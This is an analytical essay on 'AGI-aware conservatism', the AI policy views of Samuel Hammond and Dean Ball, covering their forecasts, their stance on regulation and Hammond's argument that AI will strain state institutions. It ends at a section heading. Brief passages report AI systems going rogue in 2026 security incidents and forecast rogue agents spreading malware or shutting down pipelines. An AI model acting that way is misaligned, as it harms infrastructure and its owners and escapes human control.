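# AGI-aware conservatism: writers who expect transformative AI and oppose precautionary regulation

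## Who holds this view and what its terms mean

AGI-aware conservatism is a label for a position in the American debate over artificial intelligence. The few writers who hold it expect AI to match or exceed human experts soon, but oppose most laws that would restrict AI before the harms those laws address have been observed. They write from right of centre, and most have worked at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank in Washington. They use other names for themselves. Samuel Hammond, an economist, has called himself a "techno-realist", and Dean Ball, a policy writer, calls himself both a classical liberal and a conservative. The AI they expect is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, though authors draw the line in different places.

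The combination is unusual because most people who expect such systems soon want governments to control them tightly. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* collected the reactions. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent.

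Opponents of AI regulation tend to doubt that transformative AI is coming, or at least that it is dangerous. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose podcast covers AI risk, Ball said that one side worries about safety and wants to regulate, while the other answers that there is no such thing and everything will be fine. He found this "deeply obnoxious". In his May 2026 essay *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he complained that libertarians who fear state control of AI have mostly defaulted to denying that catastrophic risks exist. Denying the risks is not quite the same as doubting AGI, but people often do both. The AI ethics movement on the progressive left is another exception to this pattern. It presses for rules on AI but, in Ball's account, dislikes technology companies too much to believe that they are about to build anything momentous.

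Belief in AGI may also be the wrong way to group people. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, thought the best single predictor of someone's views on AI governance was how plausible they find a catastrophic loss of control to AI. By that measure Ball's position is much less unusual, since he puts the odds of a model going rogue "quite low", though not at zero. It is still somewhat puzzling, because he thinks AI could upset the balance between capital and labour, and perhaps the nation-state too, and he compares the task ahead to writing a new constitution. The prospect of such large changes leads many other people to demand controls now.

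### The writers

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) works to bring technologists and policymakers closer together in fields from energy to education. Under its "open voice policy", staff can hold their own views and disagree with one another in public, and FAI generally takes no position as an institution, so claims by Hammond or Ball are their own.

Hammond is chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and runs its AI programme. According to FAI's profile *Samuel Hammond*, he previously directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, and worked for the Canadian government as a regional development economist. He was also a graduate research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University.

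Ball writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. His *Biography* lists posts at Mercatus, the Hoover Institution and the Manhattan Institute, all on the right or in its free-market wing. It then lists a post at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI programme of July 2025. He became a senior fellow at FAI later that summer.

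On 18 June 2026, Ball (2026) announced in *That Untravell'd World* that he would join OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on 6 July as Head of Strategic Futures. The job covers the company's public policy proposals and internal governance on subjects including catastrophic risk, the labour market and relations between AI companies and the federal government. When Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported the news, he said that he saw the AI company as a new kind of institution and wanted to shape it while it was still forming. He remains a non-resident senior fellow at FAI, whose executives Graves and Bodach (2026), in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, called the change closer to "an expansion of our relationship than an exit". He had published the main statements of his position before he took the job, which is relevant to the charge that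 the view serves AI companies.

Other FAI researchers at least share the expectation of transformative AI. Drayson's July 2026 newsletter, *Updates from the AI Team*, lists their work. Blaine Dillingham, who writes on surveillance and the concentration of power, argued against a pause in frontier AI development at a public debate in Chicago. Vinny Pimpale studies what happens as AI approaches recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He has also argued that a gap in AI capabilities between states can endanger nuclear deterrence. Daniel King wants Congress to spend more on preparing the government for frontier AI. Dillingham comes closest to holding both views, but arguing one side of a staged debate is weak evidence of a settled view. Pimpale and King clearly take rapid progress seriously, but their work on deterrence and budgets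 does not show what they think about imposing duties on developers. Only Hammond and Ball have developed the position into a detailed argument.

### What they expect, and when

In December 2025, Ball told 80,000 Hours that the chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years was "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". He thought general superintelligence, meaning a system robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains, was five to ten years away, or a little longer. He already counted AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superintelligent in its own narrow field. He thought AI had arguably reached the level of the average person in many domains and would reach that of the best people in one to ten years, depending on the field.

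Ball qualified the forecast in two ways. He rejected the idea of a near-omnipotent machine, which he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because some problems take time and access to the physical world as well as intelligence to solve. He also expected a shortage of computing power to slow automated AI research for at least five years. His later writing is consistent with this view. In *2023*, a March 2026 essay named after the year in which he formed his views, he strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within a decade. He defines intelligence there as the ability to extract patterns from observed data, and he separates it sharply from knowledge. This definition allows him to expect machines that are smarter than people without expecting them to be all-knowing or all-powerful.

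Hammond has offered fewer dates. In *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 podcast interview with the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology, he said that AGI was "quite near". He expected powerful capabilities to spread into many hands, with large numbers of AI agents doing more or less what their users asked, and did not expect a single machine to take charge.

Hammond used stronger language in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, published on 2 November 2026. He renamed FAI's AI Policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy" and wrote that frontier models, the most capable general systems at the time, were already superintelligent "by any commonsense definition". He pointed out that these systems work in large teams for weeks, operate arbitrary software tools, find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades and contribute to scientific research.

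Whether Hammond is right depends on his definition of Super Intelligence. The first part describes present AI agents, which pursue goals over long stretches of work and "exceed human experts along multiple dimensions." The second part is a forecast that they may soon outdo people in every cognitive domain. A system that beats experts at mathematics and at finding software flaws, and loses to them elsewhere, meets the first part but fails Ball's test, which requires superiority in all domains. So the gap between "already" and "five to ten years" comes mostly from their different definitions, and Hammond's announcement does not mean that Ball's forecast came true early.

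A third meaning comes from the White House. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reported that the order keeps federal law's existing definition of AI, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) noted that the order gives the administration's reasons for the change but no independently established scientific definition. Hammond adopted the President's phrase but wrote that FAI would generally avoid applying it to "any old algorithm", and he recommended that the administration do the same.

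Most researchers define superintelligence more strictly, as a system that outperforms people at every cognitive task. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) applied that standard and judged current models to be far short of it. This judgement is compatible with Hammond's because the two concern different questions.

### How far each is a libertarian

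Ball is still in large part a libertarian, and Hammond used to be one.

In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball describes a "fundamental and irreconcilable tension" between his libertarianism and his conservatism, which he has grappled with since the early 2000s. He writes that he thinks with classical liberalism and loves with conservatism. On most policy questions he is a classical liberal, by which he means a libertarian who has thought about what the state is for, such as national defence, infrastructure and a stable setting for business. He calls the state a "tragic necessity" because no civilisation we can conceive of does without it. AI might one day perform enough of the state's core functions that a civilisation could. This prospect intrigues him, but it frightens him as a conservative because he distrusts every project to remake the world from the top down, including libertarian ones.

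Ball's conservatism owes much to Michael Oakeshott, the twentieth-century English philosopher who attacked the belief that politicians can redesign a society from first principles. Oakeshott preferred inherited practice to a rational blueprint, and Ball borrows Oakeshott's phrase "the warmth of untidiness" to describe what he values in the world as it is. Ball has published a paper comparing Oakeshott with Confucius, and another, "Neither Harbour nor Floor", on how Oakeshott might help in thinking about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which technological change outruns human prediction. Its title comes from Oakeshott's picture of politics as sailing on a boundless sea, with no harbour for shelter, no floor for anchorage and no appointed destination. On this view, the task of politics is to keep the ship afloat, and a government is mistaken to legislate for a future it cannot foresee.

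Ball's libertarianism and conservatism sometimes conflict. He believes that regulation builds up like brush in a forest and that an occasional "controlled burn" is necessary, and he would delete whole domains of law. He admits that this is at odds with a conservative's suspicion of quick, radical change. He does not claim to resolve the conflict, and he thinks the most important problems in life have no solution. On AI, however, the two traditions mostly agree. He dislikes both the coercion in a new rule, as a libertarian, and the confidence behind it, as a conservative. He opposes new laws on algorithmic discrimination, pricing and addiction, as well as pauses and bans on AI development. He supports regulation only for catastrophic risk.

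Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology that he had been "a hardcore libertarian" until studying history led him to see property rights, the rule of law and religious freedom as recent constructions. In some cases, he argued, they arose because the state grew stronger, as new technology helped rulers to consolidate armies, collect taxes and form bureaucracies. He takes his main image from the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose book *The Narrow Corridor* (written with James Robinson) treats liberty as the product of a balance between the power of the state and the power of society. Too weak a state leads to disorder, and too strong a state leads to despotism. The Blaze's *The third way* (2026) summarises an April 2026 interview in which Hammond applied the same idea to America, saying that it stands on a "knife edge" between a Chinese-style panopticon and anarchy and needs a strong state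 that remains under the rule of law.

This is institutional economics, the study of how rules and organisations shape what an economy can do. It gives Hammond a different starting point from Ball, who asks what could justify state intervention. Hammond considers a capable state one of the conditions of freedom and asks whether the present state can keep up with AI.

Hammond and Ball differ in practice over what to do about AI companies. Hammond said in the 2025 interview that, if he could do both at once, he would impose more rigorous oversight on AI labs, with safety rules specific to powerful AGI, and declare a "jubilee" on existing regulation in most other sectors. Ball would welcome much of the jubilee, but his support for oversight is narrower and came later. They have also differed on compute thresholds, which apply a rule to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation.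 *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, a commentary on a list of propositions about AI that Hammond published in 2024, quotes his support for such thresholds as a temporary way to pick out the AGI labs. Ball told 80,000 Hours that they would "age really poorly". The label AGI-aware conservatism therefore fits Ball more closely. It also applies to Hammond because he thinks the laws most in need of change are the old ones, in medicine, finance and education, and because he wants American companies to keep building.

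### Terms for risks and rules

Ball supports state action against catastrophic risk, his one exception, but is sceptical of existential risk. He distinguishes the two by cause. By catastrophic risk he means extremely damaging events "caused by human misuse or abuse of an advanced AI system", such as a cyberattack on hospitals or the development of a biological weapon. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends human control of the future, and Ball associates it with an AI that itself wants to kill or enslave people.

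Between these two cases, an AI agent that nobody has told to attack anything might do serious damage that stops far short of extinction. Hammond expects occasional "rogue AIs" that shut down a pipeline or mount a ransomware attack. Tom's Hardware reported numerous security incidents in 2026 in which AI systems went rogue. Under Ball's wording, such an event is not a catastrophic risk, however much the damage costs, because no person misused the system.

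Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Ball defines alignment as a system's ability to adhere robustly to a given set of values. He divides the problem into three questions: whether engineers can make a system do this at all, what the values should be, and who gets to choose them. Even a perfectly aligned system can help a criminal, which is why Hammond argues that much of the trouble ahead will come from AI that does exactly what its user asks.

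Precautionary regulation restricts a technology before anyone has observed the harm it is meant to prevent. Its strongest form is licensing, which requires a developer to get official approval before training or releasing a model. Transparency duties are much lighter. They require a developer to publish its safety plans, report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers, but not to get permission before proceeding. Ball's support for SB 53, a California measure of this lighter kind, is therefore consistent with opposing licensing.

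Private governance falls between the two: private bodies oversee AI developers under the government's authority and supervision. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, is one example. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, it combines transparency requirements with mandatory audits by "independent verification organizations". The government would license the auditors but not the models. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the version she planned to introduce would also require companies to do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. That power would bring the scheme much closer to licensing, even if no official approved releases.

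The same draft includes preemption, which means that federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. For three years, it would block state laws on developing AI models but leave room for state laws on deploying them. Preemption can come with a strict federal rule, a weak one or none at all, so supporting it doesn't show how much regulation a writer wants.

Hammond's arguments also rely on two terms from the social sciences. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, and it depends on staff, technical knowledge, procurement and speed. Transaction costs are the time, money and effort spent finding partners, bargaining with them, monitoring them and enforcing agreements. Hammond combines the two in an example where everyone carries an AI lawyer. Lawsuits become far cheaper to bring, and courts that still employ human stenographers receive far more cases than they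 can hear.

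## The argument that AI will make present state institutions obsolete

The overwhelmed court is one part of a longer argument in *AI and Leviathan*, three essays that Hammond published with the Foundation for American Innovation in August and September 2023. The title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* just after the English Civil War to defend a strong sovereign. Hobbes thought that people who do not trust one another can have peace only if they hand enforcement to a higher power. Hammond asks how AI changes that bargain. He thinks most discussion of AI safety, whether about lost jobs or a hostile superintelligence, focuses on AI's direct effects and overlooks its effects on institutions. He compares this with the early 2000s, when people worried about identity theft and child exploitation on the internet, but its effects on politics, including the fall of governments in the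 Arab Spring, turned out to matter more.

The steps of the argument are scattered across the essays. Put in order, they run roughly like this:

1. Transaction costs largely determine which tasks fall to governments, which to companies and which to individuals.
2. AI will change those costs sharply, within years rather than generations.
3. People and companies will take up AI faster than governments will.
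4. So a government that stays as it is will lose functions to private substitutes, or will hold on to them only by watching its citizens much more closely.

The conclusion is conditional, because Hammond believes that a government could change along with its society. Much of his later work proposes reforms to that end, though he does not expect this change to happen by default.

### X-ray glasses and the printing press

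Hammond opens with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothing, even in old photographs and videos. Some results would be good, since a friend might notice a lump on your thyroid in time. But nobody's home would be private any more, even without a break-in. A society designed around visible light would suddenly no longer suit its surroundings.

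He lists three ways to respond. People could give up on privacy and get used to nudism. They could line their walls and wear lead underwear. Or the state could ban the glasses and build an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect everyone's eyewear. He rules out a fourth response, in which everyone agrees to leave the glasses alone. Each person gains by wearing them whatever the others do, so everyone ends up with a pair even if they would all have preferred a world without them.

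The glasses stand for AI, and Hammond thinks they are almost literal. Software can already detect people's poses in a room from how their bodies disturb a Wi-Fi signal, recognise them by their gait and reconstruct keystrokes from the sound of typing. In *Samuel Hammond on AGI and Institutional Disruption*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from October 2023, he pointed out that better software may also recover information from old recordings, such as a password from a past Zoom call.

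Hammond agrees that most people will never use AI to hurt anyone, but the few who abuse such powers can affect everyone. Many shared spaces ban peanuts, though fewer than 2 per cent of Americans are allergic to them. Nineteen hijackers changed every airport in the country. Hammond thinks America overreacted to the attacks, and notes that the fear of flying plausibly caused about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. If AI lets a few people do damage anywhere, more and more places may adopt airport-style controls.

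Hammond's historical case is the English Civil War of the 1640s. He admits that it had many immediate causes, but he sees a change in technology behind them. Printing had existed for two centuries, and the war came when the output of printed matter took off. Parliament's legal controls on the press all but collapsed in 1643, which made it easier for Puritan separatists and other radicals to find one another and organise against the Church. Within a few years the country had executed its king. In Hammond's account, printing wrecked the old kind of state and then helped to build the stronger, centralised nation states that emerged from decades of war across Europe, where he thinks modern rights took root.

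This is suggestive but only a single case. By Hammond's own dating, printing took two hundred years to produce its crisis, which fits poorly with a forecast about the next two decades. But he told the Center for Humane Technology that he expects a transition of similar size in much less time.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the machine-learning researcher David Duvenaud drew a different analogy, to the aristocracy and monarchy during the Industrial Revolution. They could see what was happening, but they mostly had no share in the enormous new source of wealth, and kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads. Duvenaud uses the example to explain how humanity as a whole might lose influence to AI, but it also applies to governments. On this model, state institutions would survive with their buildings and ceremonies intact, but decisions would be made elsewhere.

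In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object to this kind of pessimism more generally. They argue that writers who foresee permanent catastrophe underestimate the institutional dynamics that have already carried liberal societies past similar predictions of crisis. According to a podcast episode about the paper, also titled *Liberalism Forever*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, they claim that most of the standard arguments for markets and democracy survive transformative AI and that several get stronger. This is a fair challenge to anyone who predicts collapse from each new technology, but it is a weaker objection to Hammond than it appears. He thinks American government has refounded itself before, under Lincoln and again under Franklin Roosevelt, and a liberal society could do well while still losing many of its current agencies.

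### What decides the size of a state

The theory behind the first premise comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why companies exist if markets work so well. He answered that using markets involves transaction costs, and that where these are high, a company does better to hire and supervise people than to contract for each task.

Hammond applies the same reasoning to governments. A private company that wanted to build a highway might have to bargain with 500 landowners, whereas a government can take the land and start work. A pollution tax is likewise much cheaper to run than a system in which people would own rights to clean air and negotiate with every factory. On this view, the modern state grew along with industrial society because industrial life required many bargains that individuals could not practically make for themselves.

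AI lowers many of these costs at once. Software can search and negotiate for almost nothing, and a camera linked to a language model can answer a simple question about what it sees. An AI agent that follows instructions around the clock needs little supervision.

There is decent evidence that the difficulty of monitoring officials affects how a state is organized. The second *AI and Leviathan* essay cites work by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different parts of the country at different times, so the economists could study what happened as politicians became able to monitor distant officials. The state stayed small and ran on personal trust where monitoring was difficult, and modern bureaucracy followed where it became easier.

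This supports the first premise but counts against the conclusion, since cheaper monitoring made the American state bigger. Hammond recognizes the problem but doesn't resolve it. Regulators with AI might write far more detailed rules, or their offices might shrink because compliance becomes automatic. He needs a further reason to conclude that liberal governments will weaken, and he bases it on their constitutions.

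Here Hammond relies on Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor. They call a state that stays inside it a Shackled Leviathan. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) goes through their examples of this and other kinds of state. The United States and the United Kingdom are Shackled. China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 left the corridor for the Despotic Leviathan, where the state dominates. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has an Absent Leviathan, a persistently weak state. Colombia has a Paper Leviathan, because it adopted a centralist constitution in 1886 but never built the capacity to go with it. Hammond himself compares Switzerland with Afghanistan. Both have mountains, clans and little central control, but only Switzerland's cantons sit inside a deep legal order, so weakening a state does not guarantee liberty.

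In 2023 he thought that AI would affect countries differently depending on where they started. It would strengthen the Chinese government, which had tightened its control of the internet after watching the Arab Spring. A liberal government's own laws would prevent it from doing the same. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves, would still let a defendant refuse the test. The only such limit on employers is a federal law against compulsory polygraphs, and nobody could enforce it against a hidden recording of a worker's face. Private bodies would therefore do the monitoring instead.

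Hammond partly defends this outcome. Nobody has a right to free speech inside a Walmart, and a comedy club can take your phone at the door, but you can go to another shop or club. He dislikes Chinese social credit because there is only one system and no way out of it. Yet he told the Future of Life Institute that a Leviathan assembled from doorbell cameras and home assistants might be even more oppressive than a government's, because people would have nobody they could ask to change the rules. He doesn't really settle how reassuring it should be that people can go elsewhere.

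Daniel Barcay, one of the interviewers at the Center for Humane Technology, worried that Hammond's talk of a "package deal" left out people's ability to choose. Hammond replied that a surfer's skill matters, but only once there is a wave. He thinks some kind of surveillance state is probably inevitable and that the useful question is how to limit it. In a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney reject that view. They treat AI mass surveillance as a policy that countries can refuse by banning facial recognition, restricting data retention and breaking up cartels between states and technology companies.

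Hammond's examples support Schneier and Penney more than he acknowledges. China, Estonia and the United States all got the same internet and built very different things with it. He forecasts a world in 2040 divided into police states and monarchies, failed states, and open societies with strong digital governments. If one technology can lead to all of these, politics must account for much of the difference. His examples are still consistent with a weaker and more plausible claim, that no country will keep exactly the arrangements it had before. Schneier and Penney say only that bans can slow the technology down.

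### The default path

In the third essay, Hammond assumes that the American government barely changes. He calls the result techno-feudalist because people come to depend for security and order on whichever private organisation they have joined. He does not mean the word as an insult and says that some people would prefer such a world.

His model is the taxi industry. Cities used to license drivers and grant monopolies. Then Uber and Lyft matched drivers with riders directly, and ratings replaced licences. By his figures, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years. The taxi commission survived, but most of the market had moved to platforms that governed it in other ways.

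Hammond expects something similar in food inspection, workplace safety, drug approval and commercial law. A government inspector may visit a farm once every few years, while a private underwriter could install cameras and check it all day. But taxis are an easy case, because a passenger knows by the end of the ride whether the driver was any good. Patients cannot tell whether a drug will cause a tumour in ten years, so their star ratings would be worth little. Hammond predicts that AI underwriters will eliminate such gaps in knowledge "outright", and perhaps they will, but Uber is not evidence for it.

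The essay sets out a timeline for these changes. Between 2024 and 2027 most online content becomes synthetic, the news media and Hollywood turn against AI, "weakly agentic" AIs leak out and spread malware, and open platforms begin to check that their users are human. From 2028 to 2031 more and more office jobs disappear, and AI lobbyists flood congressional offices with emails and calls. From 2032 to 2035 regulators lose track of the economy, and AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts and push disputes into private arbitration. By the end of the 2030s many families have left the public schools, and the federal government is little more than a set of contracts with technology companies. After 2040 America is made up of scattered private cities. The story stops around 2045, when engineers in one of those cities are about to switch on a superintelligence and nobody is left who could prevent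 them. Hammond admitted to the Future of Life Institute that he gets "a little bit tongue in cheek" by this stage, but the ending reflects his main reason for writing, which is that governments may fall apart before people need them most.

Only the 2024–2027 predictions are old enough to check, and they have until the end of 2027 to come true. The rogue AI incidents of 2026 resemble the leaked agents he predicted, but none matched the Morris worm, the program he compared them to, which all but shut down the early internet in the late 1980s. Platforms such as Reddit and Stack Overflow were closing off their data by October 2023, but this had already begun when he made the forecast, so he deserves little credit for predicting it. Whether most online content is now synthetic depends on whether one counts pages, words or what people read.

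In February 2026, Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* reported that AI-written comments were inundating lawmakers and that AI-generated filings were flooding courts around the world, particularly from people who represent themselves. Hammond had expected the flood in Congress at least two years later and the one in the courts at least six years later, so he seems to have been right about the direction but to have expected the change too late. However, a flood of filings does not yet mean that courts have to sort cases by type and turn some away, and only court statistics can show how large the flood is.

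### When filing costs almost nothing

Hammond calls this mechanism a denial-of-service attack, a term from computer security for disabling a website by sending it more requests than it can answer. He applied the term to regulatory agencies in the third essay, and in an interview with Forethought he also discusses attacks of this kind on courts. "Attack" is slightly misleading, because nobody has to intend any harm. He likes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which the front row at a game stands up to get a better view, so the row behind has to stand too, until the whole arena is standing and nobody sees any better. Schneier on Security explains that many institutions are exposed to this because they relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received.

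The numbers in this example are the author's invention and describe no real office. An office can decide 12,000 filings a year and receives 10,000, so it keeps up. Each filing costs $500 to prepare. AI cuts that to $5, and filings rise to 40,000 a year. The office now falls behind by 28,000 cases a year. Someone who files at the end of the first year waits two years and four months for a decision, and someone who files a year later waits four years and eight months. Filers' total spending on preparation falls from $5 million a year to $200,000.

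The queue would deter some claims, because a claim is worth less if the answer is years away. It would also attract people who want delay, such as a company trying to hold up a rival's permit.

The office could charge a fee. How high it must be depends on how filers respond to prices. If a given percentage change in cost always changes filings by the same percentage, a fee of about $270 brings filings back down to 12,000. If filings instead fall linearly as the cost rises, the fee must be about $460. Neither fee would clear the 28,000 cases already waiting, since the office would then be taking in as many cases as it decides. A fee would also exclude people according to what they can afford. Some of the 30,000 extra filings are junk, but others come from people with valid $200 claims who could not afford to pursue them when filing cost $500, and a fee would shut them out again.

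Or the office could automate. To keep up, its software has to decide 28,000 of the 40,000 filings (70 per cent) with no human involved. Suppose half of those filers lose, an appeal also costs $5, and everyone who loses appeals. Staff who can handle 12,000 cases, and are already fully occupied, then receive 14,000 more. The office has to automate the appeals too, and people will lose their cases without any official having looked at them.

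Hammond forecasts that the surplus filings will go to private arbitration, with AI judges that read terabytes of evidence and rule in an afternoon. For a dispute over an unpaid invoice, that could well be an improvement. But both sides have to accept the arbitrator, and the loser may not pay unless a public court makes him. Arbitration is also of little use for disability benefit or building permit applications, because only the state can grant those. So commercial cases would probably leave the public system first, and the applications that only the state can decide would stay in the queue.

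Private alternatives also sort their customers. Hammond himself gives the example of insurance, where low-risk people tend to leave the common pool once an insurer can identify them, which makes cover more expensive for everyone who remains. AI is very good at identifying them. He can imagine people with perfect credit scores and driving records living among others like themselves, much as people in rich neighbourhoods with private schools already do. The Forethought interview treats the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government after scarcity. When the interviewer suggested that life there might look different to a guest worker, Hammond answered that conditions were better than in some other places and "pretty bad" in Qatar. His answer is weak. The freedom to leave protects only people whom another provider wants to take.

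The same interview covers almost the opposite problem from the flood, in which AI allows officials to enforce existing laws more perfectly. Many laws are bearable because most breaches go unnoticed. Drivers put up with a speed limit partly because the police ignore anyone who is slightly over it. A system that fined every driver for every second above the limit would in effect create a different law, even though the wording stayed the same. The same could happen with tax, employment and licensing rules. An agency that enforced the rules this thoroughly would be following its statute exactly, and legislators might have to rewrite the statute quickly.

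### Ball's version

Ball focuses more on the purpose of institutions than on their workload. In WBUR's *Why America isn't ready for the AI revolution* (2026), a radio interview, he said that AI most directly challenges the large technocratic state that grew up after Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, although it will also collide with the wider constitutional structure. He said this regulatory state rests on the idea that the government has to solve coordination costs, and gave zoning as an example. Property owners in a city cannot all negotiate with one another, so the city decides what may go where. If each owner had an AI agent, the agents could negotiate, and the city might need to intervene less. He qualified the example ("maybe not exactly in zoning"). He also wondered whether AI models might take over weather forecasting from the responsible federal agency.

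The presenter, Meghna Chakrabarti, replied that better zoning and better forecasts sounded like good news. Ball agreed, and offered the Food and Drug Administration as a harder case. Clinical trials assume that a disease is the same in every patient, but Parkinson's may not be quite the same in any two people, and AI might one day design a treatment for a single patient. The country would then have to replace a regulator and the whole industry that has adapted to it. The agency's rules would rest on an outdated theory of disease, a problem that has little to do with coordination costs.

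Ball's zoning board loses its purpose because people can reach agreement without it, whereas Hammond's court cannot keep up with a growing need for it. A city could close the board, but closing the court would make matters worse, because if millions of AI agents strike bargains for their owners, a fair number of those bargains will end in disputes that somebody has to decide.

Zoning is also less simple than Ball's sketch suggests. AI agents can reduce the expense of bargaining, but neighbours fail to agree for other reasons too. An owner whose plot blocks a new railway line has a strong incentive to hold out for an enormous payment, and a more capable agent will make the owner better at holding out. Bargaining also cannot begin until someone has settled who owes what to whom. If a tower would shade a garden, for example, someone must decide whether the developer has to pay for the lost sunlight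 or the gardener has to pay for a shorter tower. Agents can trade such rights once they exist, but assigning them is a political decision, which is close to what Chakrabarti meant when she said that representative government is supposed to make rules for the common good.

Ball's answer to her was mainly historical. The New Deal was one of several foundings in American history, and he thinks its era is ending for many reasons, including culture and the breakdown of politics. He therefore does not blame AI alone for what he calls the death of the republic. He hopes for a new founding and fears "an imperial presidency". His claim is more modest than Hammond's forecast because it does not depend on AI causing all the damage. It is also harder to test, since almost any change in American government over the next decade could count as the end of an era.

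### Whether the state gets weaker at all

Hammond's third premise, that society adopts AI faster than government does, is in tension with his account of how AI will spread. He told the Future of Life Institute that AI will spread quickly because it can take over a human's part in an existing process without anyone redesigning the process. He said we will probably have AGI before we get rid of the last fax machine. No institution has more old processes than a government, so by this reasoning government could also adopt AI quickly. He concedes that bureaucracies look extremely exposed to AI, and that Microsoft, the federal government's biggest IT supplier, could put it on every official's desk.

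He answers that government may get the software without changing how it is organised. A statistician at the Bureau of Labor Statistics may soon produce the monthly jobs report by pressing a button. A company would move that person to other work, but government posts are much harder to change. Drug trial procedures are also written into law, so the regulator can adapt only as fast as Congress legislates.

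The argument seems right for agencies whose procedures are fixed in statute, but less convincing where officials already have the discretion they need. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* discusses a programme at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal health insurance agency, that uses AI in prior authorisation, the check an insurer makes before agreeing to pay for a treatment. Critics say the programme in effect puts a bounty on denying care, though the same tools could also speed up approvals. Either way, a large agency has begun to automate decisions about citizens without a major reform of government.

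The constitutional barrier may also be incomplete, because if private companies do the monitoring, the state can subpoena what they collect. Hammond describes a friend at the Federal Trade Commission who was reading through 40,000 subpoenaed emails by hand. The friend's team of 30 people polices competition in the whole drug industry. A language model could pick out the five worst examples of misconduct almost at once. Hammond tells the story to show how far behind the government is, but it also shows how much stronger the government could become with no new legal power.

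*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives a reason to fear a state that is too strong. Governments have always needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and the paper suggests that this dependence may have done more than elections to keep them responsive. A government that could get its revenue and soldiers from machines would need its people less. The paper notes that where a state does not have to tax its citizens, they participate less in politics, and the state can use its wealth to keep elites and the military loyal. This resembles the Gulf monarchies that Hammond takes as a preview.

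Hammond's balance between state and society puts an AI company and a pensioner on the same side, so it is too coarse to describe a government that loses ground to the company and gains power over the pensioner in the same year. His later work is more even-handed about which way power might shift. In his second essay of 2023 he expected a "net weakening" of liberal governments, whereas *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes the twin risks of a despotic Leviathan with better surveillance and an absent one that has lost its legitimacy to private actors. The two could also come in sequence. Hammond warned in 2023 that governments would be tempted to clamp down "in a totalitarian fashion" once they saw AI as a threat to their sovereignty, so a state that was losing its functions might be the most likely to expand surveillance.

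## Reforming government and putting AI to work in it

Hammond wants to remove old rules from most of the economy, but he also wants a much more competent government. Many other supporters of deregulation think an incompetent state is safer. In *White House Policy on AI*, Hammond (2023) asked a House subcommittee to weigh the risks of using AI in government against the greater risks of adopting it too slowly. He calls the neglect of AI's effects on institutions the Horseless Carriage Fallacy, likening it to seeing the car as merely a replacement for the horse.

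Hammond's best example is the Food and Drug Administration, which approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year. Google DeepMind had just published a model that found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable, and Hammond asked what would happen if medicine sped up in the same way. The agency could not handle 5,000 new drugs a year, let alone 50,000. On this view, a slow regulator restrains technology just as a strict law does, because either can keep a drug from patients. The comparison slightly overstates how much AI could speed up medicine. A wrong prediction about a crystal does almost no harm, but drugs have to go through trials in people, and the backlog may form there before they reach the agency.

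Ball also wants a capable state, but a tiny one. He told 80,000 Hours that the early federal government had about 1,000 employees, and that the ideal government after AGI might look more like that than like today's. AI would do the agencies' technical work, and politicians would return to making political decisions. This division is harder to draw than it sounds, because a seemingly technical question, such as how many side effects to tolerate in a useful drug, is partly about whose interests count. Hammond told the subcommittee that the goal was not to downsize the bureaucracy "per se" but to free its staff for more valuable work, though he has also imagined a future with no civil service.

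### "Firmware-level" reform

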